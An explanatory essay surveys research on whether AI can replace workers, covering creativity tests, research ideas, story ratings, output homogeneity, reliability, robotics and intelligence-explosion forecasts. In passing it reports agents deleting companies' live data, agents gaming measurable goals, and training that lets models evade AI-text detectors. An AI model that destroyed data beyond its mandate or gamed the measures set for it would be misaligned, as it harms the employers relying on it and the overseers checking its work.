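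Good ideas can go unnoticed when there is no quick way to check them. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 molecules, only one of which would make a good antibiotic. A proof checker might get through 1,000 short proofs overnight, but chemists have to make each molecule and test it on bacteria. If they can test only ten, chosen at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of including the good one. Even if they found it, years of trials on animals and people would follow. To be as useful in chemistry as in mathematics, AI therefore has to be much better at picking out its best ideas.

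### What the discoveries refute

The permanent proofs show that AI can produce a correct and important result that no person had found. They refute the claim that AI can only approximate what people have already made, if that claim is meant to rule out such results. The weaker claim that AI recombines human ideas may still be true, but it also describes a great deal of human mathematics. AI still has limits within mathematics. P versus NP remains open, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

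People posed all the problems in the first table, some of them famous for generations, so the models needed no insight to choose them. METR warns that even a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. Commentators have compared mathematics with chess, and De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics in the same way. But chess always has the same goal, whereas mathematicians also decide which questions deserve years of work. A better test of whether AI systems can do that would be whether mathematicians take up the questions they pose.

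Success in mathematics may also be weak evidence of ability in work that nobody can check so precisely. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A planner has to find out what the couple want, which they may not know themselves, and no program can confirm in advance that the seating plan will work.

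## How original are AI's ideas, writing and designs compared with people's?

People have to judge how original and how good a short story or a logo is, because no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof. The same is true of most creative work in ordinary jobs. Language models score higher than the average person on simple tests of originality, and readers often prefer a model's stories when they don't know who wrote them. But the most original people outscored every model in the largest comparison, and models tend to repeat themselves and one another.

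### Naming unrelated words

Psychologists often test creativity by asking people for unusual uses for a paper clip or a shoe. This is slow, because judges have to rate every answer. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, introduced a quicker test, the Divergent Association Task. A person names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, which usually takes about a minute and a half, and a program scores the first seven valid ones. The program represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word on billions of web pages. "Cat" and "dog" have similar lists because they appear in similar contexts. It then calculates

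score = 100 × average over all pairs of words of (1 − cosine similarity).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the distances, multiplied by 100, between four words from one person's answer.

| | bag | bee | burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| bee | 77 | | |
| burger | 74 | 76 | |
| shoes | 50 | 86 | 86 |

The six distances average 74.8. "Bag" and "shoes" lower the score because people use them in similar contexts. Replacing "shoes" with "office", another word from the same answer, would raise the average to 80.7. With all seven words, this person scored 78, which is about average. Someone who listed parts of the body scored 50, and someone whose list included "hippo", "tomato" and "violin" scored 95.

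The score is only a rough guide to creativity. Its correlation with the originality of people's answers to the uses test ranged from 0.13 to 0.50, depending on the sample and the version of the test. It also doesn't measure whether an idea is any good. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) raises this objection for AI in particular, and compares language models with a program that picks words at random.

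### The average person and the most creative tenth

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models scored higher than the average person. GPT-4, at its most random setting, averaged 85.6, higher than 72 per cent of people's scores. But no model reached the average of the top half of people, and the top tenth scored higher still.

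If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is higher than about 79 per cent of individual scores, and the average of the top tenth higher than about 96 per cent. A model that scores below the top half's average can therefore still outscore most people. A model's rank also depends on its settings and on the people it is compared with. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, ranked GPT-4 above 96 per cent of people.

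An average score also does not show how often the same words recur across lists. The word people chose most often, "car", appeared in only 1.4 per cent of their lists, whereas "microscope" appeared in 70 per cent of GPT-4's. GPT-4-turbo, a later version, used "ocean" in more than 90 per cent. A single GPT-4 list may therefore look original, but a hundred of them would look much less original than lists from a hundred people.

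Making models larger improves their creativity less and less. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models, the largest with 2.4 trillion weights. Making a model ten times as large added about 1.5 points on average, less than a quarter of the standard deviation among people. The gains shrank as models grew, and the same happened with film plot summaries.

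Other tests of creativity have similar results. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed research up to June 2026 in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*. They found that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, but that the best people still did better than the models. Part of the models' advantage depends on how many ideas they produce.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues concluded that fears of AI soon replacing creative professionals are premature, but lists of words are limited evidence for such a broad claim. They also found that people's haikus and film synopses were more varied in meaning than GPT-4's, though those writers were probably more skilled than the general public, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

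### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Research ideas test originality better than word lists do, because somebody can carry them out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 experts in language technology to write one idea each. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then put all the ideas into the same style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the AI's by their wording. Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews.

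On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant, but it was about 0.45 standard deviations, so the scores overlapped a great deal. The overall ratings were almost the same, at 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the experts' ideas.

The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in only the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also found it hard to agree. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked high or low, the groups agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

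In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher received an idea at random, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it, spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores before and after the ideas were carried out.

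| Score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four measures. People's ideas ended up ahead, but there were only 19 of them and 24 from the AI, and the final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI's early lead disappeared, but not whether people's ideas were better.

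A manager choosing between the written proposals would have favoured the AI's. In the first study, reviewers' overall ratings rose with novelty (a correlation of 0.73) but barely correlated with feasibility (0.10), so an idea could score well without being practical. Much newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar weakness in Epoch's tests.

The agent also repeated itself, and only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though its prompt listed the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. There was no verifier to pick out the good ideas, and the best AI judge that Si and colleagues tried agreed with the experts only 53 per cent of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models reviewing papers focus on technical validity, and focus less on novelty than expert reviewers do.

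### Better stories that resemble each other

People who use AI for ideas can end up with similar work even if each of them benefits. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with these ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar than the ones people wrote without AI.

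Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the AI's ideas, but readers get a narrower choice. The same could happen in business. A bakery that asks a chatbot for a slogan may get a better one than its owner would have written, but if every bakery in town does so, the slogans may be too similar to distinguish them.

### How similar are different models' answers?

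Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often give similar answers, so using several models may not solve the problem. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They measured similarity much as in the word test, but between whole responses, and a higher number means the responses are more alike. In 79 per cent of the sets of 50 responses from one model to one request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

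Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Models do seem to converge, but less than the original numbers suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that responses to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

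Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. At that rate, two people who each ask one of these models have about a 65 per cent chance (0.805 × 0.805) of both getting a river. Most other topics produced more variety. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but nobody knows how often they would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online sample but left out the results because they suspected that most of the answers had come from AI.

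*StoryScope* (2026) compares stories by people and five AI models on their narrative choices instead of their wording. The models' stories clustered tightly, well apart from people's, and remained separate after the researchers edited the style. People made rarer narrative choices on average. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites another study in which elements of a model's plots recurred each time it wrote a story, while people's plots rarely recurred.

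Models from different companies still have recognisable styles. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. This is consistent with the other findings, because two models can tell much the same story in different styles. A recognisable style is also a form of repetition, since a model that wrote differently every time would be hard to identify.

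### How preference training can narrow a model's output

Developers use human preferences to make models more helpful, and this can turn a slight majority taste into an almost universal answer. Typically, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model. In a common version of the method, the ideal result is

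new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β),

where β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour.

Suppose a model is equally likely to compare time to a river or a thief, and 55 per cent of people prefer the river. A standard reward model would score the river higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

| β | Chance of a river after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
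| 0.05 | 98% |

With a small β, the thief almost disappears, although 45 per cent of people preferred it. The reward model has learned an average taste, and training keeps favouring whatever scores highest. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each example and found that reward models matched people's ratings less well where tastes differed, even when the responses were of similar quality overall.

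Preference training could narrow output in this way, but it may not be the main cause. Companies reveal little about how they train their models, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may also resemble each other because they share training data or were trained on text from other models.

### What makes answers more varied

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 then repeated fewer words and scored higher on the word test, but very high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method that limits the model's choice of words according to how confident it is, and 81 per cent of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that earlier tests with human judges had shown no gain in variety from min-p, so its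 failure is weak evidence about other remedies.

The researchers tried changing the prompt instead. In one version, they told the model to write as a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to work out what most models would say and do something else. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not establish whether the answers were better. Changing the prompt takes little effort, and a company could do it for its customers automatically. Neither group tested a change in training, so it is unclear whether that would work better.

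### Whose stories readers prefer

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 people rate short stories for quality and how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote three on similar themes (*Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*). Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher and could not reliably tell which stories AI had written. 24 Канал's *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026) attributes the preference to the AI stories' simplicity and clear structure.

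The large number of readers makes it fairly certain that people preferred these three AI stories to the three human stories. But six stories are too few to represent fiction in general, and choosing different human authors might have reversed the result.

Expert judges have been more critical. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* describes a 2024 study in which professional writers applied a set of creativity tests to short stories. Stories by language models passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as those by successful authors. *Fabula* (2026) lists writers' common complaints about AI prose, including clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralistic endings. General readers may not mind these faults, or may even like a story that is easy to follow.

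Experts don't always prefer people's work, though. *Fabula* also reports a 2025 experiment in which Chakrabarty and colleagues further trained models on particular writers' works. The models then wrote short passages in those writers' styles that succeeded in blind tests with judges trained in creative writing. Bland prose therefore seems to come partly from a model's default style, which further training can change. But the models were imitating particular authors, so the results are stronger evidence of skill than of originality.

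Success in blind reading tests may not carry over to commercial design, which has to satisfy a client as well as please an audience. A reader who enjoys a story has no brief to compare it with. Logos and advertisements were among the few projects that agents passed in the 2025 Remote Labor Index, but a year later a leading model still put too much into Epoch's chart.

### How much a label changes the verdict

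People rate the same text lower when they think AI wrote it. *The authenticity penalty* summarises 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which labelling creative writing as AI's work lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average. The effect was 0.24 standard deviations, so the average reader who saw a human label gave a higher rating than about 59 per cent of those who saw an AI label. The AI label lowered ratings by a statistically significant amount in 14 of the 16 experiments. In the Villanova study too, AI stories did best with readers who wrongly believed that a person had written them.

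AI judges share this bias. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that the authorship label affected models about 2.5 times as much as it affected people. Both human and AI judges could praise a feature under one label and criticise it under the other. Hiding the author's identity therefore matters just as much when an AI does the judging.

Publishers have reacted more strongly to AI writing than the 6 per cent drop in ratings would suggest. In March 2026, Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a check flagged about 78 per cent of it as AI-generated, according to *StoryScope*. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that other authors have lost book deals after being accused of using AI. Readers may not notice AI writing, but *Frontier models need only one text* found that leading models now detect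 it about as well as specialised software. However, further training can defeat some detectors. *StoryScope* cites research in which training models to imitate human style cut the detection rate for creative writing from 97 to 3 per cent.

Part of a novel's appeal may be that a particular person wrote it, and an AI can't supply that by writing better prose. Buyers rarely wonder who wrote a product description, so a label saying AI wrote it probably matters less there, but the 16 experiments tested only creative writing.

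## Are the three capabilities necessary for replacing a worker, and would they be enough?

Most workers never redesign their own minds or change the rules of a field, so an AI probably doesn't need to do either to replace one. It probably does need to learn, because almost every job requires some learning. Even an AI with all three capabilities could be a poor replacement if it made too many mistakes, couldn't do manual work, or cost more to supervise than it saved.

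The tests so far cover separate projects and tasks, not whole jobs, so they can't directly show whether a job requires any of the three capabilities. The indirect evidence concerns whether average workers use a capability, whether something else can substitute for it, and whether AI's failures in real jobs come from lacking it.

### Self-programming

People change their routines but don't edit their own brains. A bookkeeper who sends out a wrong invoice might add a checklist. Experience also changes the bookkeeper's brain, but the bookkeeper doesn't choose which connections to strengthen.

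Developers can also improve an AI from outside. AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose because developers trained new models and testers built a better harness, not because agents rewrote themselves on the job. AI wrote some of the code for those models, but a client only needs the finished product. An employer could install next year's model much as it now updates its payroll software.

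The recorded failures don't suggest a lack of self-programming either. For example, the agent that delivered only eight seconds of video needed to watch it, which doesn't require rewriting its own program.

A defender of the condition could answer that developers will never hear about many of the faults that matter. For example, one office may have a supplier who sends every invoice twice, and no AI company will release an update for that. Someone in the office has to change the procedure, and if the AI can't, it will always need a human assistant. This is a good reason to let an agent edit its own instructions and checklists, which current agents can do, but not to require that it redesign its model.

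Self-programming may also matter because an AI could use it to acquire the other abilities, which is why people who expect recursive self-improvement care about it. It could then lead to AI replacing workers even if their jobs don't require self-programming.

### Learning new rules

New employees have to learn things like who approves expenses and which customers pay late. O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists a skill called Active Learning, roughly the ability to understand what new information means for one's work. According to Singulariki's *Originality*, which compiles O\*NET data, at least 381 of 894 occupations require it. That count includes only occupations that also require originality, so the full number is probably higher.

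Notes and retraining can do part of this work, but they may not give AI the better ways of thinking about a problem that people often find after sleeping on it. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who studies how AI agents perform in practice, describes this gap in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argues that research on continual learning has mostly tried to prevent forgetting instead. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

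It is hard to tell how many failures come from weak learning. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, writes that when AI fails at office work, it is often because nobody gave it enough context. An employer could check this by supplying the missing information. For example, an agent might put tables in a report for a client who hates them. If one correction fixes the problem for good, the agent lacked only a fact, but if it still uses tables after 20 corrected reports, it isn't learning. Epoch's cluttered chart looks more like a failure to learn, because the model had many examples of the house style.

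Supplying context also requires someone to know what is missing, and an agent that doesn't notice its own confusion will carry on without asking. So some lasting learning seems necessary for most whole jobs, and this is the best supported of the three conditions. But a new clerk mostly learns facts and ordinary local rules, which is much less than learning a new kind of logic.

### Creativity

O\*NET's *Browse by Abilities* defines originality as the ability to think of unusual or clever ideas, or to develop creative ways to solve a problem. O\*NET rates its importance to each occupation from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counts as important. Originality meets that standard in 395 of the 894 occupations (44 per cent). These occupations employ only about 30 per cent of US workers, according to Singulariki, and their share of employment varies widely between sectors.

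| Sector | Workers in occupations where originality is important |
|---|---|
| Education | 60.2% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 58.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 44.0% |
| Health care and social assistance | 35.6% |
| Manufacturing | 25.4% |
| Administrative and support services | 16.0% |
| Retail | 14.5% |
| Construction | 11.8% |

Fine artists have the highest rating, at 4.4, followed by art directors and fashion designers. Many other occupations barely reach 3. Treasurers and controllers, who manage an organisation's money, average 3.13 in O\*NET's ratings by eight analysts, and the average and spread imply that seven gave a 3 and one gave a 4. All eight gave a 4 to the ability to tell when something is wrong, an ability closer to what agents lack when they hand in broken files.

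The 30 per cent figure is also a generous estimate of how many jobs require making something no one has made before. O\*NET's definition covers a teacher who finds a clever way to explain fractions, even if thousands of teachers have already used it. Very few of these workers need to transform their field. One creative person can also supply ideas for many others, as when a chef writes a menu that 50 cooks follow.

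But job ratings may miss small improvisations. In 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), Tan Dapeng, a professor of mechanical engineering, gives the example of a nut that is slightly off the standard size. An experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by hand and then tightens it. Nobody would list this as creative work, yet a machine that couldn't do it would stop the production line. A cook who runs out of cream and a receptionist with two guests booked into one room also have to improvise.

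These cases show that many jobs need adaptability, but not that a worker has to produce entirely new ideas. The mechanic has probably dealt with many such nuts before. AI can already make small inventions of this kind on a screen, such as GPT-6 Astra's notation for keeping track of games.

### Reliability and the cost of checking

An AI with all three capabilities might still fail in ways that employers don't test for. In *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, Granger points out that employers test applicants for the skills a job needs and take for granted the abilities all people share, such as avoiding bizarre, catastrophic mistakes. They don't check, for example, that an applicant won't put a phone in the coffee machine. The chapter predates ChatGPT and its examples of AI errors are old, but Narayanan notes that agents have since deleted companies' live data.

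Small mistakes also add up. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and a task has 20 steps, then

chance of no mistakes = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 per cent.

The table shows how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer, assuming that mistakes are independent.

| Steps | 98% right per step | 99.5% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% | 90% |
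| 500 | 0.004% | 8% | 61% |

People make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them. If the agent caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.2 per cent of steps would stay wrong, and its chance of completing the 20 steps correctly would rise from 67 to 96 per cent. Better self-checking can therefore help as much as a large gain in skill.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which employers need to know. Suppose an agent handles 70 per cent of invoices correctly. If it always succeeds with seven suppliers and always fails with three, the employer can give it only the seven suppliers' invoices. If it fails at random, someone has to check every invoice. Narayanan calls this property consistency. His team also measures whether an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell if it has succeeded,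 and whether its failures are recoverable. Across models released over roughly two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. These measurements predate the models of autumn 2026.

The cost of checking often determines whether AI is cheaper than a person. Suppose a person charges $60 for the 20-step task and an agent costs $5, but a third of the agent's attempts fail and a person has to redo them at the full price. If checking each result costs $10, the average cost is 5 + 10 + 20 = $35. If checking costs $40, the average is $65, and the employer would do better to hire the person. Even if the agent were free, the average would still be $60, the same as the person's price.

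### Judgement, tacit knowledge and accountability

Doing a task well is only part of many jobs. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging code, the part that AI has sped up most, was perhaps a third of the work, so doing it instantly would make an engineer only 1.5 times as productive. In a September 2026 note, he wrote that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the "interstitial tasks", the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks.

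Some of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words. 潮新闻 describes a chemical plant where experienced workers can tell what a certain vibration or level of noise means as soon as they hear it. Even an AI that learned perfectly could not learn this from a manual that left it out. Besides the ability to learn, it would need sensors, access to the plant, and time with people willing to explain what they hear.

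Accountability is another requirement that a model can't meet just by getting smarter. If an AI payroll agent underpays 300 people, the employer can't discipline it, and those people will want someone to put things right. This doesn't necessarily require one person per job. Employers already answer for much of what their staff do, and a manager could sign off the work of 50 agents if checking it were quick enough. Regulation can be a firmer barrier because some rules prohibit the use of current AI, and better models won't change that unless governments change the rules.

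### Physical work and the state of robots

The number of jobs that require manual work depends on what counts as manual, since even a payroll clerk types. Based on Singulariki's figures, construction, manufacturing, retail and health care together employ about 60 million people in the United States, well over a third of its workforce. Some of these people work in offices, but the total leaves out most drivers, cooks and hotel cleaners.

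Robots are already common in factories, though most don't look like people. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that the number of industrial robots in use grew by 9 per cent in 2025 to a record 5 million. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, mostly for work outside factories. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between these practical machines and the humanoid robots that make the news. Driverless taxis are also practical robots, and they don't need hands because the car is the robot's body.

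Humanoid robots are entering factories one workstation at a time. The Chinese company Aitu is testing robots that pick up pieces of fabric and place them for sewing. They successfully separate pieces of one type of fabric 97 per cent of the time, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Aitu estimates that such a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, but its chief executive told 潮新闻 that the robots worked at only 20 to 30 per cent of a person's efficiency. At 25 per cent, a robot running around the clock would do three quarters of the work one person does in an eight-hour shift.

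Robots can be very reliable at narrow jobs. In one trial at an electronics manufacturer, a different company's robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or about one every 13 seconds, according to People's Daily. That suggests an error rate of at most about 0.13 per cent on that task. It doesn't show that the robot could do the next job on the line, and a robot that has learned to handle one material may struggle with another.

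Training humanoid robots for new tasks is slow. Reuters visited a centre in southern China where people wearing headsets guide the robots through simple work such as sorting crates. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) reports that an experienced trainer may need 50 attempts to get one usable movement, and a novice 300. Tang Wenbin, who runs a robotics company, said that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working".

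Hands are a particular problem. According to Newman, a human hand can make about two dozen separate movements and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have more joints than that, and others have thousands of sensors in a fingertip, but none combines this flexibility and sensitivity with enough strength and durability. Newman warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts.

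Employers are planning to use humanoid robots anyway. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, far fewer than the 5 million industrial robots already at work. None of the three capabilities would solve these problems directly, although an AI that learned from fewer attempts would make robots much cheaper to train.

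### Will better models remove the remaining obstacles?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call their view "AI as Normal Technology", expect AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but gradually. Models improve first, then companies turn them into products, people start using them, and finally organisations rearrange their work around them. Narayanan compares this last stage to the arrival of electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric one, and it took 40 years to develop layouts that made good use of electricity. He thinks the last stage will also take decades for AI, so no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

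As evidence, Narayanan cites translation, where AI came close to human quality almost a decade ago but employment stayed roughly stable. One reason is that cheaper translation increases demand. Higher demand supports translators' jobs only while people still do some part of the work. If AI did every part better and more cheaply, it would do the extra translation too.

Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many goals that a computer can measure, and that progress there spreads to other work. For example, researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also proved good at writing and making images. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Cindy Wu, a critic he quotes, objects that most of the difficulty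 lies in turning vague aims into measurements that AI can't game. Patel replies that the data behind language models improved mainly through better filtering and artificial examples, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the timing in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly. He sees an over 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to control robots that fold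 laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

Their main disagreement is about whether AI can keep improving itself for many rounds on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports why Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thinks it might not. He estimates that AI companies get about 35 per cent of the discoveries they could from their chips, and that automated researchers could raise this to 90 per cent. Research would then be about 2.6 times as productive, but going from 90 to 99 per cent would add only another tenth, and the companies would then need more chips. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) reports that Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies this question, thinks neither a shortage of data nor a gap between laboratory and real-world performance would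 stop an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan disagrees with Patel and Kokotajlo partly because he is addressing a different question. He accepts that AI may eventually build its own successors, but he doubts that skill at tasks with checkable answers will bring creativity and judgement. He also thinks many of the remaining obstacles lie outside the model, in regulation, software that doesn't connect, and knowledge nobody has recorded. AI could therefore surpass human experts by 2030, as Patel predicts, and most offices could still take another 20 years to reorganise, as Narayanan predicts.

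The two views conflict more directly if such an AI could also do the reorganising, for example by interviewing staff, redesigning their work or starting its own company. Narayanan thinks people can and should refuse to let AI own and run companies, even if it behaves well. How soon AI replaces workers would then depend on politics as well as on what AI can do.
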